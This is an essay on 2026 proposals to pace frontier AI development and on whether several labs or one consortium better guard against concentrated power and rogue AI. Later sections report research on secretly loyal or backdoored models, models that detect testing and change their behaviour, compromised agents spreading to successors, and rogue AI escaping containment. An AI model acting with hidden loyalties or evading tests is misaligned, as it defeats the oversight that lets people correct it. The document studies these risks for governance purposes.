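In January 2026, Amodei still considered slowing down basically impossible because autocracies would carry on while democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. But on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should start slowing the growth of AI capabilities now.

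He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when others first called for one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models provide far more evidence. Amodei believes companies could greatly reduce the danger if they gained an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and spent that time on alignment.

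His plan has three steps: outside evaluators in every frontier lab, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian states. Companies and governments need not take these steps strictly in order.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants every frontier company to permanently admit a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the lab with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

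Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. It could because the step requires no coordination between competitors, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed.

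Other evaluators have less access than METR, which is on the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on this level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle level will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

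These terms give METR considerable freedom, but the companies still choose who evaluates them. A Reuters report carried by NDTV adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the evaluators but argues that the labs have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a more hostile article in The American Conservative, questions the evaluators' independence, noting that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are a good argument for letting someone other than the company choose the evaluators, though they do not show that METR's findings are biased.

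Embedded evaluators do not by themselves create a consortium, because competitors learn only what the evaluators publish. Two labs could both admit METR and still keep all their research secret from each other. Amodei thinks the evaluators matter for pacing mainly because they could verify whether companies keep any promises they later make to slow down.

### Limits agreed among companies in democracies

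In the next step, which comes closer to a consortium, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested they could limit the amount of compute used in training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

Each of these limits would affect the companies differently. A cap on compute is easy to state, but it would slow progress less and less as algorithms improved. Rules about the nature of training runs could target risky methods more precisely, for example by requiring safety tests between stages of training, but the companies would have to keep revising them as methods changed. A limit on using AI for AI research would directly address the cause of the recent acceleration. The lab whose models help its researchers most, which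 may well be the leading one, would lose the most. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs.

The companies could also agree on capability checkpoints. Holland & Knight describes a rule under which a developer whose model shows a certain capability could not train it further or release it until the model meets specified alignment standards. The firm's example is the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities without human help at a certain success rate.

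Suppose the companies set that rate at 50%. A lab whose model succeeded 30% of the time could continue training. If a later version reached 55%, the lab would have to stop until the model met the agreed standards, which might require tests showing that the model stays within its permitted environment and does not hide what it is doing. Nobody would vote on individual models because the companies would already have chosen the threshold and the standards.

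This kind of checkpoint would stop the leading lab first. A competitor whose model succeeded 40% of the time could keep training until it reached the same threshold, so the leader would lose some of its advantage and single-developer control would become less likely. The leader would also have an incentive to argue for a high threshold or for standards that its own models already meet.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. He also had doubts about relying on voluntary agreement. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way of pacing, because it would also cover those that refuse to cooperate.

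### Coordination with authoritarian states

In the last step, the governments of the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition in Amodei's essay, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of the more ambitious ideas is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares this to SALT, the Cold War arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles.

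He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips, so China would have to discuss slowing down with a country trying to preserve its lead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump also rejected the call to slow down and said "whoever wins AI wins".

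The two governments did agree on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House established with China. Amodei (2026) welcomed it in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline lets the two countries share information but does not limit what either country's labs can train.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

The heads of Anthropic's main competitors responded to the September essay almost immediately. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours. But only one of the three other leaders committed his company to any part of Amodei's plan.

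Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post reproduced by Zee News' *It can take over the internet*. He called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would admit them too. He did not mention agreed limits or coordination with China in the post.

Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, wrote only "Dario is right". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he also reshared a July interview in which he had proposed that AI companies review each other's models before release. Each developer would give its competitors early access so they could look for security risks. This idea is not in Amodei's three steps, and it is the only company proposal in which rivals would use each other's unreleased models.

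According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details still needed work. He linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body. The antitrust lawyer Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the three leaders endorsed "variations" of Amodei's request.

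### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his proposal in July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. The AI industry would fund a similar body and the government would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. The body would test frontier models before release, at first only those that companies volunteered. If the risks became severe, it could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

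That last power would make the body something like a consortium, because its members would decide together how quickly to develop AI. But FINRA has authority because most US brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. An AI company that disliked the result of a voluntary review could ignore it or stop submitting models. Hassabis's body could slow companies down only if membership were compulsory, or if customers and governments refused to use unreviewed models.

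The other labs praised the proposal. Altman called it "thoughtful" and Musk called it "a good starting point". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent" and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. None of these comments committed a company to submitting its models or accepting the body's decisions.

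Despite the praise, the three also disagreed about the role of government. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Altman proposed an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would use access to AI models and markets to influence countries. Hassabis's plan leaves more of the work to the industry than the other two do.

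### The White House Accord

The companies' joint commitment was much weaker than any of these plans. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

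They agreed to set up four layers of control:

- monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems

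All four layers operate separately in each company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, so one company's audit may be much stricter than another's. The companies' only joint commitment is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

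### Amodei's turn to legislation

By the end of November, Amodei was putting more weight on law than on agreement between companies. He wrote in the sequel that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone, so he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains his five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

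| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and report serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control; let regulators block training, internal use or release |
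| Embedded evaluators | Make every frontier company admit them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Stop companies from using a much more capable model to advance its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work |
| Pacing | Block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety |

The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. Even if training took no time, a company that had to wait 90 days after each major advance could complete only about four a year, or about six with a 60-day wait. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The limit's effect would depend heavily on how the law defined a "much more capable" model, because a company might avoid the limit by making many small improvements.

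Amodei proposed no values for the capability thresholds and would let an agency set them. He now prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power. Under such a law, all the companies would follow the same rules, but a regulator would decide when to stop a training run. This is regulation rather than a consortium, because the companies would not have to share anything with one another.

Critics doubt how much the principles would achieve. Thezvi agrees with several of the principles but argues that a company could easily produce a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little, and that mandatory tests need real consequences. Others question whether Anthropic's lobbying matches Amodei's essays. He says in the sequel that states should be free to regulate more strictly than the federal government in most areas. But according to Diario TI, a draft bill from Anthropic that came to light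 in October would have overridden state laws.

According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic also independently delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

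Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and plans to add more than 100 others, including some who lead work on capabilities. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for capabilities research, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require. He describes all these measures as experiments, so the company could drop them if its competitors do not follow.

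Hours after the sequel appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal, which relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no specific role. Amodei welcomed one part of OpenAI's approach, a common measure of capability based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Any agreement based on capability thresholds would need a common measure of some kind. But Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about whether companies or the state should enforce the limits.

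### What each company would keep

None of these proposals would merge the companies or have them build a model together. The table uses the five elements of a consortium to compare what each proposal would require the companies to share.

| Proposal | Information | Safety research | Computing power and money | Access to models | Decisions on training and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Only what evaluators publish | No | No | Evaluators only | No |
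| Amodei's limits agreed among companies | Probably, to compare models | No | No | No | Common limits, set in advance |
| Musk's peer review | Security risks that rivals find | No | No | Rivals, before release | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Standards and methods of testing | No | Funding for the body | The body's testers | Possibly a joint slowdown |
| White House Accord | Best practices, at regular meetings | No | No | Each company's own auditor | No |
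| Amodei's legislation | Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Regulators and licensed testers | Regulators can block a model |

The companies already share some safety research voluntarily. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a lab publishes a safety technique or adopts a responsible practice and others copy it. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practices. Such copying may work well for practices that help with recruitment, but it is less likely to spread expensive precautions that neither recruits nor customers notice. A lab can also withhold any technique that gives it a commercial advantage.

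Computing power also moves between competitors, but through ordinary sales. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Anthropic decides for itself what to train on the capacity it buys, whereas in Bengio's network an umbrella body might distribute chips for a common defensive purpose.

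## Whether several labs would hold less dangerous power than one

One of the main arguments for a consortium is that it would stop too much power from gathering in one place. The argument has four steps:

1. Very capable AI gives whoever controls it exceptional power.
2. A single holder of that power faces few effective checks.
3. Several holders of similar strength can check one another.
4. A consortium keeps its members similar in strength.

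Bengio's network would do more to keep labs roughly equal than the companies' 2026 proposals, because its members would share their research. Under the companies' proposals, a leading lab could keep most of its advantage.

### Why one holder would be dangerous

Bengio's version of the argument is that democracies are fragile, and if one member of his network stopped being a democracy, the others could keep it in check because they would have AI of comparable strength. He expects that a few people in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, and adds that great power tends to corrupt. He also thinks authoritarian governments are more likely to make reckless decisions about AI because they lack the checks that correct a ruler's mistaken beliefs.

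All this is a forecast, and today's labs are still much weaker than the states they operate in. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that before the leading companies signed the White House Accord, President Trump threatened to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against them if they tried to slow down. The forecast becomes more plausible if AI can replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a ruler needs, because those people can refuse an order and an obedient AI system would not.

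Forethought argues that merging the Western AGI projects into one would concentrate power in three ways. Its argument does not depend on a democracy collapsing.

The merged project would have no Western rivals. It would have more resources than any of the separate projects, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it. It would also face less pressure to prove that its AI serves society rather than its developers.

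The public would probably have less access to advanced AI if a single developer controlled it. Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself, and Forethought expects future systems to be so useful that people without them would lose much of their influence. This argument supports ordinary competition more than it supports a consortium, because Bengio's network would keep its most advanced work secret, and companies that agreed to slow down might release new models later.

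Finally, the project would grow closer to the US government. Forethought reasons that there is only one president, with limited time, so the government can involve itself more closely in each project if there are fewer of them. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to restrain each other.

Several companies in one country may not be very independent of its government. Austin writes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into several of the companies that signed the Accord. Days after the signing, Trump appointed the FTC's chairman to the task force that manages the government's relations with those companies. A government with such leverage can pressure six firms almost as easily as one. Bengio's plan is stronger on this point because labs in several countries would answer to different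 courts and voters.

### Secret loyalties

Outside experts matter most when someone has tampered with a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. That actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive of the company that trained the model.

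An executive who controlled a single training run could gain influence over much of a government. He could secretly have a model trained to favour him, and government departments might then adopt it to write software and draft advice. The model might work normally for years, then delay his opponents' messages and leave a security flaw in their computer systems during a constitutional crisis.

The position paper reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. It also reports that one widely available frontier model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior shows that a model can defer to one individual, though it falls far short of helping someone seize power.

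The most dangerous kind of compromised model would need no trigger such as a secret phrase. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe models in *AI Integrity* that would scheme for an attacker persistently and in many situations. In June 2026 they judged that models did not yet have the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to do this, but might soon.

There are signs that this could be hard to detect. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had trained to be misaligned.

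Outside experts help find secret loyalties partly because the people who install them may also control the tests meant to detect them. A competitor does not take orders from those people and would gain customers by exposing them. Forethought therefore thinks a single project could probably install secret loyalties unnoticed more easily than one of several competing labs could.

Competitors may want to find a secret loyalty in a rival's model but lack the means. They can usually study only a model's answers, and some loyalties that researchers have trained into models already escape such "black-box" audits. Finding them may require the model weights or the training records, which companies guard closely. A consortium could help if its members agreed to share these with each other's experts. None of the companies' 2026 proposals includes this. Musk's suggestion that rivals test each other's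 models before release comes closest, but he did not say whether they would see the weights.

Some measures would work without a consortium. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that US intelligence agencies test the labs' security, that private security companies try to poison frontier models, and that developers and security agencies share information about threats through a common centre.

Government testers could have their own conflict of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the only US agencies able to monitor models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has great leverage over the labs and might want the models to be loyal to it. The foundation therefore calls for an evaluator outside the executive branch.

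### Whether rules could replace rivals

A single project could have internal checks. Forethought suggests that the project could publish information about its capabilities and risks and let several companies adapt and sell its models, and that the law could limit its ties to government. The project could also be barred from activities such as making money, buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

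Forethought thinks these protections would be less robust than having several projects, because they would be a matter of policy rather than "competitive survival". A company can't remove its competitors as easily as a project can repeal its own rule. Forethought also asks what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it became enormously powerful.

This is a serious problem, but internal checks may still work. Democracies give their armed forces a near monopoly on force and control them largely through rules. Those rules work partly because soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders or report them. An AI lab may soon have few people who can do the same. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside frontier companies. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February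 2026 to 26% in August. Staff cannot report misconduct they never see, which weakens internal checks at every lab, however many there are.

Some safeguards would be harder to reverse than an ordinary rule. Forethought's 2026 design, for example, would divide encrypted model weights among the founding countries. If the technique worked, it would partly answer Forethought's 2024 objection that it had seen no plan for a single project that seemed close to robust enough.

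Competition can also end if companies merge, governments take them over, or one lab pulls so far ahead that the others no longer restrain it. Forethought's comparison is strongest where rivals are independent and likely to remain so.

### Rivals that become partners

A consortium could weaken the rivalry that is supposed to keep its members honest. A lab may win customers by exposing a competitor's misconduct, but if that competitor is also a partner, the lab may lose access to shared research and the scandal may damage the whole group. The members would also share interests that conflict with everyone else's, including an interest in rules that smaller firms could not afford to follow.

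How much the members remain rivals would depend on what they share. Labs that exchange safety methods and warnings about incidents still have good reasons to watch each other. They would have fewer if they shared profits, and fewer still if they owned each other's models. Sharing models could also spread a secret loyalty. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a compromised AI agent could influence the training of its successors. If several labs used the same compromised agent for research, it might compromise all their next models.

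Joint decisions can concentrate power even when the labs have separate owners. If five labs decide by majority vote what each may train, three can decide for all five. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but any one lab could then block a decision that the other four thought essential for safety.

Bengio warned in 2023 that if regulators allowed only a few labs to work on the most dangerous systems, the people controlling those labs might hold "dangerously excessive power". He therefore relies on the labs' mission, their independence and multilateral checks as well as their number. But powerful members could ignore the mission and the checks, so Forethought's objection to a single project also applies to the network. It applies less strongly because the labs could act as one power only if they all broke the rules together or the honest ones did nothing.

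### Whether the labs would stay equal

Labs that start out equal might not stay equal if AI does more and more of their research. Pistillo and colleagues explain this with Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 90% of a lab's research work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the lab's research would go about 10 times as fast as before. At a lab where AI did 95%, research would go about 20 times as fast, twice the speed of the first lab.

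Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so without the waiting they would take about a fifth as long. The lab that removes people soonest therefore gains an advantage, and it may not be the most careful lab. Frontier companies expect that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. They expect AI agents to develop their own successors without any human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

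Two of the measures Forethought suggests against a runaway leader would directly narrow the gap between it and its rivals. Requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best would prevent it from hoarding its AI or charging monopoly prices, and would help the public as well as rivals. But the leader could still cut customers off, so the government would need to be able to enforce the rule quickly.

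The other measure would require the leader to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of its effective compute. If that compute grew tenfold each year, rivals could buy a model about a year old. If it grew a hundredfold, the model would be only about six months old. The rule would therefore keep rivals within a tenfold gap in effective compute even when progress accelerated, although nobody knows how much power a lead of that size would give.

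Selling the weights protects better against a leader that turns hostile than cheap access does, because the leader could not take the weights back. But it also creates more copies for thieves to steal.

Both remedies require regulators to know what the leader's best model is. If a rule counted only released models, a lab could evade it by keeping its best model for internal use. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies' disclosures of how far they have automated their research with AI are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures. They propose that a US government centre develop a minimum standard of disclosure.

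Forethought believes that countermeasures like these could make it very unlikely that one project gains a decisive lead, if governments implemented them well. It still expects the leading project to be hugely powerful. Sharing current research within a consortium could keep its members closer in capability than the sale of old models would. The labs in Bengio's network would share research with each other, but the network would have no right to the research of the companies now in the lead.

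### Nobody elected the labs

Even if several labs restrained each other, the public might have no say in their decisions. Austin applies this objection to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and will fund. SAFA will coordinate incident reports and the testing of models before release. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. But Austin points out that FINRA works only because the government's Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, and SAFA has no such overseer.

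Austin makes a similar criticism of the White House Accord, which a few executives and officials agreed privately, with no public vote or decision by Congress. She cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The polls are good evidence that people want someone other than the companies to set limits, but the pollsters did not ask whether people would prefer several labs to one.

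In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the AI industry design its own regulation. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any that became inconvenient.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. The bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also expects pay to undermine the evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, he writes, so an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

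The law that Amodei proposed in November would partly address this by stopping companies from withdrawing evaluators' access when they disliked a report. It would not remove the difference in pay. Doing so would require public funding or limits on evaluators taking jobs at companies they had assessed.

Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, objects in *Slippery slop* that self-regulation assumes democratic government cannot manage the risk, although the United States has regulated railways and nuclear energy. She wants the authorities to enforce existing laws on negligence and defective products, and Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. Breaking them up would be another way to disperse power, and would not require the resulting companies to coordinate.

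The objection is weaker against Bengio's network, because elected governments would negotiate its funding and mission, giving the labs an indirect mandate. But voters could not see most of the work, and people outside the member countries would have no vote. A single national project under an elected government might have a clearer mandate than either Bengio's network or a group of companies. An arrangement can achieve either legitimacy or the dispersal of power without the other.

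### A citizens' assembly

Some critics would give the decision to ordinary citizens. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang (2026), argue that a slowdown needs a witness every side can trust. They argue that evaluators who are brought in by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They call for a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

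Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* outlines a way to consult the public more broadly. Within months, AI chatbots would ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, and models would combine the answers into a draft. Participants would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally alongside referendums, would lead to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text.

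Companies have consulted the public on limited subjects, which is some evidence that parts of this could work. In 2022, Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, and the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Neither company asked participants to decide whether it should stop a profitable training run.

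Landemore admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because the chatbots' users may not represent humanity. The models that combined their answers would also be biased, since their outputs often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in international surveys. The labs would also control the means of consulting the public about them. She proposes that the United Nations convene the final assembly to prevent the labs from taking over the process.

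The resulting text would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. That is slow, given that the companies expect AI to be developing its own successors by 2028.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Kevin Frazier, 2026) proposes a narrower scheme with stronger enforcement. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Companies would have to train models on one of these to win certain federal contracts. This would give citizens influence over how models behave, but not over how fast the labs develop them or what the labs agree among themselves.

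Random selection is controversial. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book on replacing elected politicians with ordinary citizens, argues that her programme would remove what makes democracy democratic. This criticism applies less to an advisory assembly on AI, which would leave parliaments in place, but it would apply more if the assembly could overrule them. An assembly could give a consortium's limits more legitimacy, but governments would still have to enforce them.

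### Forethought's verdict

Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain about this. It is more confident that nobody should be sure centralisation would be good. It could not tell whether centralisation would, overall, reduce racing or improve protection against theft.

Forethought says it could be wrong if someone designs a single project with robust checks, or if regulators prove unable to control several competing projects. Much also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might reasonably accept more concentrated power to reduce it even modestly.

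The comparison is also between one project and several that need not form a consortium. Forethought's worries about a single project would largely apply to a consortium whose members agreed on everything and shared everything.

Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters much more than whether there is one project or several. A single project could give unchecked power to a small group close to the government, or it could be accountable and sell its services widely. Several projects could face regulation that prevents disasters or regulation that merely wastes their time. Good versions of both depend heavily on the US government, which would have to run the single project or regulate the several projects competently. A government that could not be trusted to run one project might also fail to regulate several.

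## Whether several labs protect against the failure of one

The other main argument for a consortium is that it could survive the failure of one of its members. Suppose one lab in Bengio's network produces a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose. If the members had shared their research, the other labs would have good AIs at least as capable as the rogue one and could use them against it. If the first lab had been far ahead of the others, its rogue AI could become the dominant power on the planet.

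Aircraft designers accept that a plane with several engines is more likely to have one fail, because the others keep it flying. For this to work with AI labs, their failures have to be independent, so that some good AIs remain when one goes wrong. Those AIs also have to be able to contain the rogue one, and the labs have to stay roughly level in capability.

Bengio wants the labs to share research partly to keep their capabilities at a similar level. He warns that a company that kept an important discovery to itself could become a single point of failure even if it had competitors. The companies' 2026 proposals would not require them to share advances in capability, so his argument supports those proposals much less than it supports his own network.

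### A worked example

Whether several labs are safer than one depends heavily on containment. Suppose, for illustration, that a single lab has a 0.10 chance of producing a rogue AI, and that nobody can contain it. The chance of disaster is then 0.10. If there are three labs, each with the same independent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271. Without containment, disaster is therefore nearly three times as likely with three labs as with one.

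Let *c* be the chance that the other labs contain any given failure. Each lab then has a 0.10 × (1 − *c*) chance of causing a disaster, and the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − [1 − 0.10 × (1 − *c*)]³. This is lower than the 0.10 for a single lab only if *c* is more than about 0.65. Three labs fail nearly three times as often as one, so they have to contain about two-thirds of their failures to be as safe as one lab.

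Belonging to a consortium could also change how often each lab fails. Shared safety research might lower the risk, while racing might raise it.

| Chance that each of three labs fails | Chance that at least one fails | Containment needed to be safer than one lab at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (shared research halves the risk) | 0.143 | about 0.31 |
| 0.10 (no change) | 0.271 | about 0.65 |
| 0.20 (racing doubles the risk) | 0.488 | about 0.83 |

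Adding labs does not automatically help. With five labs at 0.10 each, *c* would have to exceed about 0.79. More labs might make containment more likely, but they would have to improve it faster than they added new sources of failure.

The example treats every failure as equally bad and counts a contained failure as harmless, although containing a rogue AI might involve heavy losses. It uses the same *c* however many labs have failed, even though each failure would leave fewer defenders. It also assumes that no one would contain a failure if there were only one lab. If governments and other companies could contain 30% of such failures with weaker AI, the single lab's risk would fall to 0.07, and three labs would need a *c* above about 0.76 to do better.

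### Shared flaws

The example also assumes that the labs fail independently, which is doubtful. Frontier labs train similar kinds of models on much of the same data and hire from the same pool of researchers, who read the same papers. If a shared training method makes models deceptive in a way that shared tests miss, several labs could produce rogue AIs at about the same time.

Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that a shared flaw turns all three labs' models rogue at once, leaving no good AI to respond, and that the rest of each lab's 0.10 risk is independent. Even perfect containment of the independent failures would leave a 0.05 chance of disaster. If the labs could contain 90% of those failures, the total risk would be about 0.065, compared with 0.03 if all failures were independent. The break-even value of *c* hardly changes, because when some failures are shared, there are fewer separate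 failures to contain. Three labs could therefore still be safer than one, but the shared flaw limits how much they can reduce the risk.

Researchers have not directly measured how likely different labs' models are to go rogue together, but they have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly in one set of test results, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

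*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The paper warns that models used as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, which is a problem for any consortium whose members would use their own AI to check each other's.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had become known. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests shared training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. Some of the correlation would probably occur even among unrelated models, because a surprising event makes every reasonable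 forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Software engineers have tested something closer to Bengio's idea. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with 12 AI models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Even programs that fail in different ways may do so for the same underlying reason, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026).

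Correlated failures weaken the argument for redundancy but don't defeat it, at least for ordinary errors, because even less than half of the possible gain is useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. The failures were concentrated in a few recurring kinds of bug, but voting among three versions still improved reliability in practice. Ordinary errors are different from attempts to escape, though, and nobody knows whether dangerous goals would be more or less correlated across models than wrong answers are.

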